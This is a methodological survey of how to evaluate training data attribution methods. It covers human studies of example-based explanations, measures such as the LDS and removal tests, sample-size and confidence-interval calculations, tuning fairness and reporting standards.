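In Chen and colleagues' study, half the participants judged from a census profile whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, and the other half read an online biography and picked the person's profession from five options. Everyone first decided 16 cases alone, then saw the same cases again with the model's prediction and an explanation while thinking aloud. The explanation marked input features for eight cases and, for the other eight, showed the two most similar training examples, each with its true label and the model's prediction.

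The models were 80.8% and 75.4% accurate on unseen data. To observe how people handle mistakes, the researchers chose ten cases that the model got right and six that it got wrong, so its accuracy in the study was 62.5%.

| | Income | Biographies |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| People alone | 61.1% | 60.0% |
| People with marked features | 60.6% | 64.4% |
| People with training examples | 71.1% | 71.2% |

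When people saw training examples, they and the model together did better than either alone, which researchers call complementary performance. Explanations that marked features made people more likely to follow the model whether it was right or wrong. Following it when it is wrong is called over-reliance.

Chen and colleagues' counts show that the examples helped when the model had visibly misclassified both of the training examples shown. Of the 78 decisions on wrong predictions, 23 were of this kind, and participants gave the right answer in 20 of them. They gave the right answer in only 14 of the other 55. The model never misclassified both examples for a case it got right, so two visible mistakes were a reliable sign of a wrong prediction, at least in this small set of cases.

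The examples could provide this warning without explaining the prediction. The researchers selected them by distance between input features, without using the model's weights or estimating any effect on training. The true labels also gave participants information about the task. Copying the nearest example's label would have been right 63% of the time for income and 60% for biographies, and one participant reported trusting those labels more than the model's predictions. An explanation can therefore raise accuracy without being faithful in any causal sense.

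It is also unclear how much of the gain came from the examples. No group saw the model's prediction without an explanation, and everyone first decided without the model's help, so the aided decisions also benefited from a second look at the same cases. Only 13 people did each task. Chen and colleagues call their quantitative analysis exploratory and advise caution with its p-values.

### A study in which examples misled

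*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024) included the missing control. In the study, 274 people identified birds in 12 photographs, using a reference picture of each species. The model was right about seven of the 12. Participants gave an answer, saw the model's suggestion, and could then change their answer. One group saw only the suggestion. The others also saw marked features, two training images, or both. The training images were shown without labels and were the closest to the photograph in the model's last convolutional layer.

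Recording the first answer makes it possible to measure two parts of appropriate reliance, which means following the model when it is right and not when it is wrong:

- **Relative AI reliance** covers cases in which the person starts out wrong and the model is right. It is the share of these cases in which the person switches to the right answer.
- **Relative self-reliance** covers cases in which the person starts out right and the model is wrong. It is the share of these cases in which the person keeps the right answer.

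Someone who always follows the model scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second, so an evaluator needs both.

| Shown with the suggestion | Final accuracy | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.9% | 41.1% | 88.8% |
| Marked features | 65.5% | 33.1% | 83.7% |
| Training images | 65.4% | 49.0% | 79.3% |
| Both | 63.4% | 50.4% | 72.7% |

Casolin and colleagues pooled the two groups that saw training images. These people accepted correct advice more often than the group that saw marked features, but kept their own correct answers less often than the group with no explanation (95% interval for the difference, 1.0 to 24.6 percentage points). The researchers chose these comparisons after collecting the data, and the evidence is weaker for training images alone. They also entered 50% for anyone who had no cases of the relevant kind, which pulls the averages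 toward 50%.

The images probably contributed to the over-reliance because they seemed to confirm the model's suggestions. For 10 of the 12 photographs, both training images showed the species the model had suggested. When one of these suggestions was wrong, the participant saw two birds of the wrong species that resembled the one in the photograph.

Every group, including the one with no explanation, ended up more accurate than the model alone and than its own first answers. Complementary performance is therefore not evidence that an explanation helped. It can arise because people and models make different mistakes. Testing the explanation requires a comparison with people who see the same predictions without one.

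The second part of the study tested whether people could predict the model's suggestions. Participants saw an explanation for each of four new photographs and guessed which species the model had suggested. When the suggestion was wrong and both training images showed the suggested species, people who saw training images guessed that species 33.6 percentage points more often than people who saw only marked features. But people may be able to do this just by recognising the species in the two images, and Casolin and colleagues question whether their test measures understanding. A stricter test would show people explanations for some predictions, then ask them to predict the model's output on different inputs without explanations.

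### Why the results differ

The most important difference is probably the information shown with the examples. Chen and colleagues showed true labels and the model's earlier predictions, so participants could see that the model had failed on similar cases. Casolin and colleagues left both out so that examples and marked features would give comparable amounts of information. Their participants could see that the training images looked like the photograph, but not whether the model had classified them correctly.

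An earlier study by Xinru Wang and Ming Yin fits this account. It found no advantage for examples over marked features in helping people rely on a model appropriately. Chen and colleagues point out that the study showed participants only training examples the model had classified correctly, which again hid the model's failures.

The studies differ in other ways too. Speaking aloud may have made people examine the examples more carefully. Most of Chen and colleagues' participants had experience with machine learning, whereas Casolin and colleagues recruited students and online workers. Pictures may be easier to accept at a glance than biographies. To isolate the effect of the labels, an evaluator could show the same examples to two randomly assigned groups and include the labels and earlier predictions for only one group.

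Both studies test whether showing similar examples is a good format for explanations. Each uses only one way of choosing the examples, so the results don't show which attribution method a developer should use.

### How often the model is wrong

The share of wrong predictions in a study can decide which explanation wins. Suppose that people start out right on 60% of cases, whether or not the model is right. Let a be the share of cases that the model gets right, A relative AI reliance and S relative self-reliance. The change in accuracy is then roughly

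a × 0.4 × A − (1 − a) × 0.6 × (1 − S)

The first term counts mistakes that the model corrects, and the second counts right answers that people abandon. The table applies this formula to the averages from the bird study and ignores changes of mind in other cases.

| Model's accuracy | Change with no explanation | Change with training images |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | +0.2 points | −2.8 points |
| 58% | +6.8 points | +6.3 points |
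| 90% | +14.1 points | +16.4 points |

People behave the same way in every row, but those shown training images do worse than those shown no explanation when the model is poor, and better when it is good. In the last row, both groups would still do worse (about 74% and 76%) than someone who accepted every prediction (90%).

The same issue affects the income and biography results. If participants had seen right and wrong predictions in the proportions found on unseen data, and had handled each kind as they did in the study, their accuracy with training examples would be about 81% for income and 76% for biographies. The models alone achieve almost exactly the same accuracy. These estimates may be too high, because people might pay less attention to examples if the model were rarely wrong.

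A study can still include extra wrong predictions, since otherwise it would provide little evidence about over-reliance. But the evaluator should report results for right and wrong predictions separately, then weight them by how often each kind of prediction occurs in use.

### A study that can rank attribution methods

To compare methods rather than formats, everything except the choice of examples has to stay the same.

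1. Choose the queries at random from those the model got right and those it got wrong, before computing any attribution scores.
2. For each query, retrieve the same number of training examples with every method under comparison.
3. Add two controls that use the same interface. One shows random examples from the predicted class, or on the same broad topic if there are no classes. The other shows the nearest neighbours according to an encoder independent of the model.
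4. Add a group that sees the prediction without any examples.
5. Assign people to groups at random. Record their answer before they see the prediction, and again afterwards.
6. Compare final accuracy between groups, then report relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance.

The interface should show the same information about each example in every group. If only one method's examples come with labels, differences between the groups may come from the labels rather than the choice of examples. Passages should also be about the same length, since people may skip long ones.

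The nearest-neighbour control is the most demanding. Similar examples with true labels can help people regardless of what caused the prediction, so an attribution method that only matches this control has added nothing for this task. If the method does better, its choice of examples helped, but this could be because they were worded more clearly, for example, rather than because they were more faithful. The evaluator can check faithfulness by removing each method's examples and measuring how much the model changes.

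Two methods sometimes return the same examples for a query, and those queries can't help determine which method is better. If the lists are identical for a quarter of the queries, a 5-point difference overall requires a 6.7-point difference on the rest. Testing only queries for which the lists differ may be more efficient, provided that the evaluator also reports how often they are the same.

### How many decisions the study needs

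Suppose one method leads to 62.5% accuracy and another to 67.5%. For an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of independent decisions needed in each group is about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.625 × 0.375 + 0.675 × 0.325) / 0.05² ≈ 1,420

The first factor comes from the significance level and the power, and the second is the sum of the two groups' variances for a single decision. Halving the difference to 2.5 points would roughly quadruple the number, to about 5,700.

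Decisions by the same person are not independent, because some people are better at the task than others. If each person makes m decisions and any two of them have correlation ρ, the required number of decisions grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, called the design effect. The numbers below assume 12 decisions per person.

| Correlation within a person | Design effect | Decisions per group | People per group |
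|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1,420 | 119 |
| 0.05 | 1.55 | 2,201 | 184 |
| 0.10 | 2.10 | 2,982 | 249 |

In the bird study, people's final scores would have had a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points if their decisions had been independent. The actual standard deviation was between 12.8 and 19.3 points, depending on the group, which implies a design effect of roughly 1 to 2. With a similar design effect, a study with two attribution methods and the three comparison groups would need about 600 to 1,200 people.

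Casolin and colleagues had about 68 people in each group. With a design effect of 1.5, that gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference in final accuracy of about 8 points. The groups ended with similar accuracy, but this doesn't rule out a difference of a few points. The difference between two attribution methods will often be smaller than the difference between having an explanation and having none, so a small study that finds no difference between two methods is weak evidence that they are equally useful.

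Testing several pairs of methods raises the required sample size further. With three comparisons and a 5% significance level divided among them, the 1,420 becomes about 1,900. Letting each person use every method removes much of the variation between people, but what someone learns from one method's examples may affect their decisions with the next.

Adding participants can't make up for using too few queries. If everyone sees the same 12 queries, the result may depend on which 12 the evaluator happened to draw. It is better to draw a few hundred queries, give each person a random selection, and use an analysis that allows for variation between queries as well as between people.

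### What developers want from training examples

People who use a model's predictions may not be the main audience for these explanations. For *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI*, Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues (2024) interviewed ten people, six of them developers, who worked with machine learning in areas such as health care and recruitment. None had heard of training data attribution. Those who only used a system generally had little interest in its training data or no time to look at it, whereas developers spent much of their time fixing data.

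The researchers then surveyed 31 people with experience building models. Each used a mock debugging tool in two scenarios, an app that identifies birds and one that scores credit applications. The tool showed a mistake by the model and the training examples relevant to it. Participants could choose how many examples to see, up to ten, and whether relevance was based on the effect of removing an example, changing its label, or giving it ten times the weight.

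Participants chose ten examples most often, with 64% of choices, and nobody chose a single example. Since ten was the maximum, some participants might have wanted more. They said a group gave them a better overview of the error, though it had to be small enough to read. Participants had no clear preference for removing examples, the change whose effect most attribution methods estimate. Removal received 38% of choices, compared with 39% for adding weight and 23% for changing the label.

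Participants chose an action based on what they thought had gone wrong. Many suspected that the training data lacked variety and wanted to collect more data of a particular kind. A ranked list of existing examples can't show missing ones, although weak matches at the top of the list might suggest a gap. Participants also wanted to understand groups of similar errors instead of a single mistake, and to know that a fix wouldn't make the model worse elsewhere.

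These answers are preferences, and Nguyen and colleagues did not test whether the chosen settings helped anyone repair a model. Some participants tried every setting and submitted the one with the largest improvement, so their choices may reflect the improvement shown on the screen more than what they find informative. The survey is better evidence about which tasks to test. In *Exploring Practitioner Perspectives on Training Data Attribution Explanations*, Nguyen, Kortukov and colleagues (2023) had already urged researchers to base evaluations on common practical uses.

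To test debugging, an evaluator could plant a fault in the training data, such as a batch of tabby cats labelled "dog", and give each developer the resulting mistakes with one method's examples. The evaluator would record whether the developer identifies the fault and how long it takes, then apply the proposed repair, retrain, and measure accuracy on tabbies and on everything else. One control group should get random examples, and another should get training examples sorted by loss, which may reveal wrong labels without any attribution. Some planted faults should be gaps in the data, so that the test also covers faults that a list of examples can't display.

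### Judging attribution by the training data it helps choose

Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) argue in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* that attribution should be judged by whether it improves developers' decisions about which text to train language models on. They distinguish this from simply using attribution scores to pick documents for the next run. Examples that taught the model something may be redundant once it has learned it, so the most influential past examples need not be the best ones to train on next. An explanation could be more valuable if it identifies a property of the data, such as a style or structure, that developers can look for in other collections.

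They want developers to test such a property on new data against ways of selecting text that take less computation and human effort. Each method should get the same total resources, including those spent discovering the property. Suppose a project has 100 GPU-days and attribution uses 30 of them. That leaves 70 for training a model on the selected data, while a quick text classifier might leave 99. If developers can reuse the discovery in ten projects of this size, attribution uses only three GPU-days per project. Counting these resources can separate methods that otherwise perform equally well, such as gradient cosine and BM25 in DATE-LM's selection task.

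The paper reports no new experiments. Its main example is a 2025 study by Zachary Coalson and colleagues, who used influence functions to find text that made a 160-million-parameter model produce toxic language. Removing the 10% of documents with the highest scores reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half of all documents reduced it by 33% but worsened perplexity by 21%.

Examining individual words gave better results. Part of each document's score came from common function words, or from isolated words in harmless text. The researchers adjusted for this and penalised about 2% of tokens during training, choosing places where high scores clustered. In models of up to a billion parameters, toxicity fell to between a quarter and a tenth of its original level without much loss of fluency. Tokens chosen with the small model also worked for the larger ones.

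This is good evidence that attribution can guide a useful change to training and that scores for whole documents can be too coarse, but it is weaker evidence for a reusable rule. As Matlin and colleagues point out, the larger models trained on the same text with the same tokens marked, so the experiment doesn't show whether the pattern holds in another collection. The experiment also doesn't show that influence functions do better than a simple classifier for toxic words once the resources they require are counted. Matlin and colleagues say their position fails if rules derived from attribution can't beat selection by perplexity or by a classifier on new collections with the same total resources.

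Improving a model by acting on an explanation does not prove that the explanation was right. Suppose attribution ranks legal documents highly for a reasoning task, a developer concludes that legal argument teaches reasoning, and adding more legal documents raises the score. The cause might instead be that legal documents are long and carefully edited. To find out, the developer could train one model with extra legal text and another with the same amount of long, carefully edited text on other subjects. If both improve equally, the attribution scores still led to better training data, but the developer was wrong about why it helped.

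## Ranking methods when the measures disagree

These measures often rank different methods first. The table shows what a high score on each measure would mean and a simple baseline that can score well without explaining anything.

| Measure | Claim it tests | Baseline that can win | Main source of error | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out correlation | Removing this one example would change the readout | A method that gives every repeated example a score of zero | Seed noise, redundancy | Often thousands of training runs |
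| LDS | The scores predict readouts after training on random subsets | The same method run on a model that never saw the data | Seed noise, effects that don't add up | Hundreds of runs or more, reusable for every method |
| Removal test | The answer depends on the listed examples | Random examples of the same class or relation | Other copies left in the data, choice of k | New runs for every method and list length |
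| Tail-patch | More training on the listed examples would raise the answer's probability | New text that states the answer | Misses what the model has already learned | One training step per passage or list |
| Planted-cause recall | The method finds the data that taught a known behaviour | Text search | Planted examples that are too easy to find | One trained model and a control |
| Class tests | The top example belongs to the right class or subclass | Any example with the right label | Labels say little about causes | Little or no retraining |
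| Rated relevance | A reader can see the connection | Text search | Raters judge similarity, not influence | Raters' time or calls to a judge model |
| User study | The examples improve decisions | Similar examples shown with their true labels | Too few people or queries | Often hundreds of participants |

Zero may be too low a baseline for the LDS. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) computed TRAK scores on GPT-2 before and after fine-tuning it on WikiText-2, and tested both sets of scores against retrained fine-tuned models. The scores from before fine-tuning had an LDS of 0.182, compared with 0.161 for those from after. In other experiments, TRAK scores from networks with random weights also had an LDS above zero.

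The gap of 0.02 is too small to show that fine-tuning makes the scores worse, but an LDS of 0.161 in this setting is no evidence that the scores reflect what the model learned during fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues also point out that the LDS compares scores with models trained by the same recipe, so it can't test an explanation of a particular checkpoint.

### Three methods and four winners' lists

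Suppose an evaluator compares influence functions, gradient cosine and text search on the same language model. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Measure | Influence functions | Gradient cosine | Text search |
|---|---|---|---|
| LDS | 0.40 (1st) | 0.31 (2nd) | 0.05 (3rd) |
| Removing the top ten, drop in log-odds beyond the control | 0.6 (2nd) | 0.9 (1st) | 0.1 (3rd) |
| Planted-cause recall@10 | 0.62 (2nd) | 0.55 (3rd) | 0.98 (1st) |
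| Rated relevance, 0 to 3 | 1.2 (3rd) | 1.5 (2nd) | 2.3 (1st) |
| Average rank | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The methods have the same average rank, although they are very different. Dropping one measure breaks the tie. Influence functions come first without rated relevance, gradient cosine comes first without planted-cause recall, and text search comes first without the LDS. Someone who prefers one of the methods could therefore defend a set of measures that favours it.

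Ranks also discard the size of the differences. A gap in recall between 0.55 and 0.62 might be due to chance, while a gap between 0.62 and 0.98 probably isn't, but both count as one place in the ranking. Averaging the raw scores instead would require deciding how many points of relevance equal one point of log-odds, and there is no sensible way to do that.

An average can also count the same quality twice. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) studies a related problem, identifying which parts of a prompt an answer relied on. Removal tests and the LDS ranked the methods in largely the same order, and methods based on leaving one part out tended to rank higher on both. A third measure produced a different order. Averaging all three ranks would have counted much the same evidence twice.

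The intended use settles the choice better than an average does.

- A developer wants to predict how the model would change without a large part of the data. The LDS is the closest test, so influence functions are the best choice.
- An engineer wants to delete the training examples behind a wrong answer. The removal test matches this, which favours gradient cosine. If the data contains many copies of the error, the engineer could then use text search to find the rest.
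- A reader wants passages that help check an answer. Text search does this best, provided that the interface doesn't say the model learned the answer from them.
- An investigator is looking for poisoned documents whose wording is unknown. Text search's recall of 0.98 is little help here unless it holds up with reworded documents and lookalikes.

Before computing any scores, the evaluator should name the measure that will decide the ranking. The other measures can still rule a method out. For instance, if gradient cosine scored best on the removal test but returned the same list of training examples for every query, something would be wrong with either the method or the test.

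### Agreement between methods

When the measures conflict, an evaluator might look for examples that several methods agree on. In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) measured how much 12 methods agree. The methods came from four families, which use gradients, the model's internal states, embeddings from separate models, or shared words. They fine-tuned seven language models of up to 8 billion parameters on each of five tasks, including mathematics, coding and reading comprehension, then compared the methods on 1,000 random training documents for each of the 35 resulting models.

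Agreement between methods was measured in three ways. The first compares the vectors that two methods use to represent documents by checking whether the same documents lie close together in both. The second is the rank correlation between the methods' scores. The third takes pairs of documents and uses one method's scores to predict which document the other method ranks higher; random guessing would be right half the time.

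Methods from the same family usually had similar vectors, but their scores agreed only moderately. Pairwise accuracy was consistently above 0.75 only within families. Across families, the only combinations above 0.65 paired a word-based method with an embedding model. The scores of gradient methods were almost uncorrelated with those of embedding models. These patterns were similar across language models.

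Earlier studies had found that methods from different families perform similarly on benchmarks. Schoenegger and Roth suggest that such methods may agree about which of two documents matters more, even when their full rankings differ, and they call for experiments to check this. Their pairwise test is weaker support than it seems. For each query, it fits a single weight to the difference between one method's scores, and the weight can be negative. If τ is Kendall's tau between the two rankings, then

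pairwise accuracy ≈ (1 + |τ|)/2

An accuracy of 0.65 therefore corresponds to a tau of only 0.3 or −0.3. The test also scores a reversed ranking as highly as a matching one. This could explain why gradient similarity and a Hessian-based method had high pairwise accuracy but negligible average correlation. Their rankings probably agreed for some queries or models and were reversed for others. A developer who substituted one method for the other would then sometimes get the examples in reverse order.

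Two methods can have similar benchmark scores but succeed on different queries. Suppose each finds the planted source for 60 of 100 queries. They might succeed on the same 60, in which case the second method adds nothing, or share only 20 successes, in which case the two together find the source for every query. Each method scores 0.60 either way, so the evaluator should also count how often both methods succeed, only one does, or neither does.

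Agreement between methods also doesn't show that an explanation is correct, because methods can share a flaw. With the usual loss, influence functions and gradient dot products both tend to give low scores to examples the model has fitted almost perfectly, so both can rate an example as having little influence even when the model learned the answer from it. BM25 and TF-IDF, another text-search formula, agree because both count shared words.

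Agreement across families is harder to explain by a shared formula, but the results may still reflect the same surface similarity. For the skateboarding picture in *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution*, even encoders that never used the generator returned skateboarding scenes. In a less obvious case, Schoenegger and Roth found that gradients, internal states and embeddings often placed refusals of unsafe requests near answers about the model's knowledge cutoff date, although the subjects are unrelated. Both kinds of example may teach the model to give a fixed reply, or the results of all three methods may reflect the format. Changing the training data and retraining would help to distinguish these explanations.

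Two scores can disagree and both be correct. With two duplicates, for example, 0 is the correct leave-one-out effect and 0.5 is the correct average effect over random halves of the data.

The low agreement between families also lets people choose a method for the answer it gives. Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone could report only the method that supports their claim about the data. Either side might do this in a dispute over whether a company trained on a publisher's books. Both should have to commit to a method and its settings before seeing any lists, and to disclose the results from every method they tried.

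### Unequal tuning

A developer who tunes a new attribution method but runs the others with default settings can make the new one score higher even if it is no better. *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) measured how much settings matter by varying them for TRAK, TracIn, LoGRA and several versions of influence functions. Each LDS was computed with 50 retrained models. The tasks were handwritten digits, a two-class version of CIFAR-10, and WikiText-2 with GPT-2. Three settings shared by several methods often made a large difference.

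- **Regularisation** is the constant added to the Hessian's diagonal. Raising it from 0.0001 to 0.01 tripled the LDS of one version of influence functions.
- **Projection dimension** is how many numbers a method keeps when it compresses a gradient.
- **Training epoch** determines which checkpoint supplies the gradients. A checkpoint from epoch 5 was best for the digits and did poorly on the two-class images. Later checkpoints sometimes gave a lower LDS, which Wang and colleagues leave unexplained.

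The settings also interact. TRAK's developers were surprised to find that keeping more numbers per gradient could lower its LDS. Wang and colleagues trace this to too little regularisation. With 8,192 numbers per gradient, TRAK did badly when the regularisation constant was low, but once they had tuned the constant, it did better than with smaller projections. Their default for TRAK, taken from the original paper, was no regularisation. Someone who kept that default and tuned only the projection dimension would have chosen a small one and missed the better combination.

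Limits on computation can make a comparison just as unfair. In an example comparison using their toolkit, Bareeva and colleagues ran TRAK with one model, although it is designed to use several, and used only the last layer's gradients for influence functions and TracIn. They acknowledge that both choices reduce quality. The results show how those versions perform, but they don't establish which method is best when each runs as intended.

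Tuning for the LDS requires retraining models, which is impractical for large language models. Wang and colleagues therefore propose a way to set the regularisation constant without retraining. Influence functions in effect split the gradient into directions and multiply each by 1/(e + c), where e is the curvature in that direction and c is the constant. If c is tiny, a few nearly flat directions get very large factors and can dominate the scores. If c is very large, all the factors are about equal, and the method ranks examples much like a gradient dot product.

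Their indicator measures where a given c falls between these extremes. In terms of the factors, it equals

ξ = (average factor) / (root mean square of the factors)

Both averages give more weight to directions that matter for the query. The indicator ξ is 1 when all the factors are equal and close to 0 when a few are far larger than the rest. The procedure tests several values of c, averages ξ over a sample of queries for each, and keeps the value whose average is closest to 0.5.

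In six settings, ranging from logistic regression to a music generator, the chosen constant generally gave a much higher LDS than no regularisation, and in many cases the LDS was close to the best available. It worked for both influence functions and TRAK. But the target of 0.5 comes from experiments. The theorem behind the method compares ξ with a quantity that, unlike ξ, requires retraining, and the method uses 0.5 in place of that quantity. None of the six settings used text. The procedure also doesn't choose the projection dimension or checkpoint, and a constant chosen for the LDS may not work well for a removal test.

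When retrained models are available, the evaluator should tune the methods on one set of queries and subsets and compare them on another. Suppose that a method has 20 equally good settings, and that each measured score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.01. The highest of the 20 scores will be about 0.019 too high. A method with only one setting has no such advantage. In practice the errors are correlated, which reduces the advantage but doesn't remove it.

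### How certain is the order?

The comparison should use the same queries and retrained models for every method wherever the measure allows, so that much of the random error cancels. If two methods' scores each have a standard error of 0.02 and their errors are independent, the difference between the scores has a standard error of 0.028. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, that standard error falls to 0.013. Separate intervals for each method don't account for this correlation, so the evaluator should compute an interval for the difference.

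Published intervals also differ in which source of random variation they cover. Li and colleagues resampled the queries in their leave-one-out test and kept the retrained models fixed. In an LDS comparison on GPT-2, Quirke and colleagues resampled 400 retrained models and kept the 50 queries fixed.

| Method | LDS | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC, exact unrolled differentiation | 0.983 | ±0.005 |
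| SOURCE, approximate unrolled differentiation | 0.387 | ±0.039 |
| EK-FAC | 0.257 | ±0.015 |
| TrackStar | 0.184 | ±0.015 |

The gaps are large compared with the intervals, so different retrained models would probably give the same order. The intervals don't show whether another 50 queries would give the same order.

MAGIC reached a Pearson correlation of 0.979, but with the seed noise that Vary and colleagues measured for GPT-2 on WikiText-2, a perfect method would reach only about 0.85 against one independently seeded run per subset. The retrained models therefore probably shared the original run's random choices, such as its data order. If so, the score is a fair test of explanations for that particular run, but weaker evidence about explanations for models trained by the same recipe with other seeds.

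Resampling only the queries is especially risky because all of them share the same retrained models. If one of those models happens to favour a method, it can favour it on every query at once. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), a study of reinforcement-learning agents, gives a formula for a similar situation, in which agents trained with several seeds all face the same maps. Applied to the difference between two attribution methods, and leaving out measurement noise, it becomes

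variance = V_run/n_run + V_both/(n_run × n_query) + V_query/n_query

Here n_run is the number of retraining seeds and n_query is the number of queries. V_run is the variation between seeds that is common to all queries, V_query is the variation between queries, and V_both is the variation that arises when a seed helps a method more on some queries than on others. Adding queries shrinks the last two terms but not the first.

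Suppose an evaluator deletes all the training examples that a method lists for any of the queries, retrains with several seeds, and repeats this for each method. The table assumes standard deviations of 0.05 between seeds, 0.10 between queries, and 0.20 for the combination of seed and query.

| Seeds | Queries | Actual standard error | Estimate from resampling queries only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 0.029 | 0.019 |
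| 5 | 2,000 | 0.023 | 0.003 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.016 | 0.015 |
| 50 | 2,000 | 0.007 | 0.002 |

With five seeds and 2,000 queries, the usual interval is more than seven times too narrow. A difference of 0.02 would look certain but could easily be due to chance.

For the LDS, the evaluator can resample both together:

1. Draw training subsets at random with replacement, keeping all the seeds for each subset.
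2. Draw queries at random with replacement.
3. Recompute every method's score on this sample, and subtract one from another.
4. Repeat a few thousand times, and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

This tends to make the interval slightly too wide, which is safer than making it too narrow. If the attribution scores come from an ensemble, the choice of members adds uncertainty, so the evaluator should also resample the members or repeat the attribution with new ones.

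The average difference still needs to be reported with its spread. A method that leads by 0.03 on average might lead by about that much on every query, or it might lead by 0.30 on a fifth of the queries and trail by 0.0375 on the rest. In the second case, the method is worse on four queries out of five, and a user would want to know which ones.

### What the libraries automate

Three open-source libraries, dattri, quanda and Bergson, compute some of these measures. The table covers the built-in evaluations that their papers describe.

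| Measure | dattri | quanda | Bergson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out correlation | Yes | No | No |
| LDS | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Flipped labels | Yes | Yes | No |
| Other planted causes | No | Visual shortcuts, images from a second dataset | Invented facts |
| Class, subclass and randomization tests | No | Yes | No |

dattri saves the most retraining. Deng and colleagues provide 5,000 leave-one-out models for each of two classifiers of handwritten digits, and 100 models trained on random halves of the data for every benchmark setting. They use 50 of the 100 to compute attribution scores and the other 50 to test them. Their own comparison tuned the methods only mildly, to avoid numerical failures, so it doesn't settle which method is best after full tuning.

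quanda offers ready-made benchmarks as downloads and concentrates on image classifiers and explanations of a single model. Its guide, quanda's *How to Assess the Quality of Attributions?*, sorts measures into ground truth, downstream tasks and heuristics, which is a useful reminder that passing a randomization test is not the same kind of result as a high LDS.

Of the three libraries, Bergson is the best suited to large language models. One command computes the LDS from retrained models, and another reports recall@k and reciprocal rank on the invented facts. Quirke and colleagues also ran a removal test on a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned mostly on biosecurity text. Filtering out the 10% of tokens that MAGIC ranked highest raised the loss on biosecurity questions by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for random tokens. That test was a separate experiment, and the papers don't list removal curves,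 relevance ratings or user studies among any library's built-in evaluations. The evaluator also has to choose matched controls and make sure every method gets the same tuning.

### What to report

A reader can check a ranking of methods, and decide whether it applies to their own use, if the evaluator reports the following.

1. **Claim.** Its exact wording, and the measure chosen in advance to decide between methods.
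2. **Readout.** The exact number measured, and whether higher means more or less likely.
3. **Target.** The change to the training data, and whether the claim concerns one model or the training recipe.
4. **Subsets and seeds.** How many of each, which random choices the runs share, whether the scores include a noise correction, and an interval for each difference that covers both queries and retrained models.
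5. **Controls.** Results for text search, random examples of the same class or topic, a model retrained on all the data, and the same method run on an untrained model.
6. **Tuning budget.** The settings tried for each method, the data used to choose between them, and the score with default settings as well as the best one.
7. **Compute.** Training runs, GPU time, storage and ensemble size for each method, with the cost of attribution separate from the cost of evaluation.
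8. **Failures.** The queries on which each method does worse than its baseline, with the examples it returned, and the queries on which every method fails.
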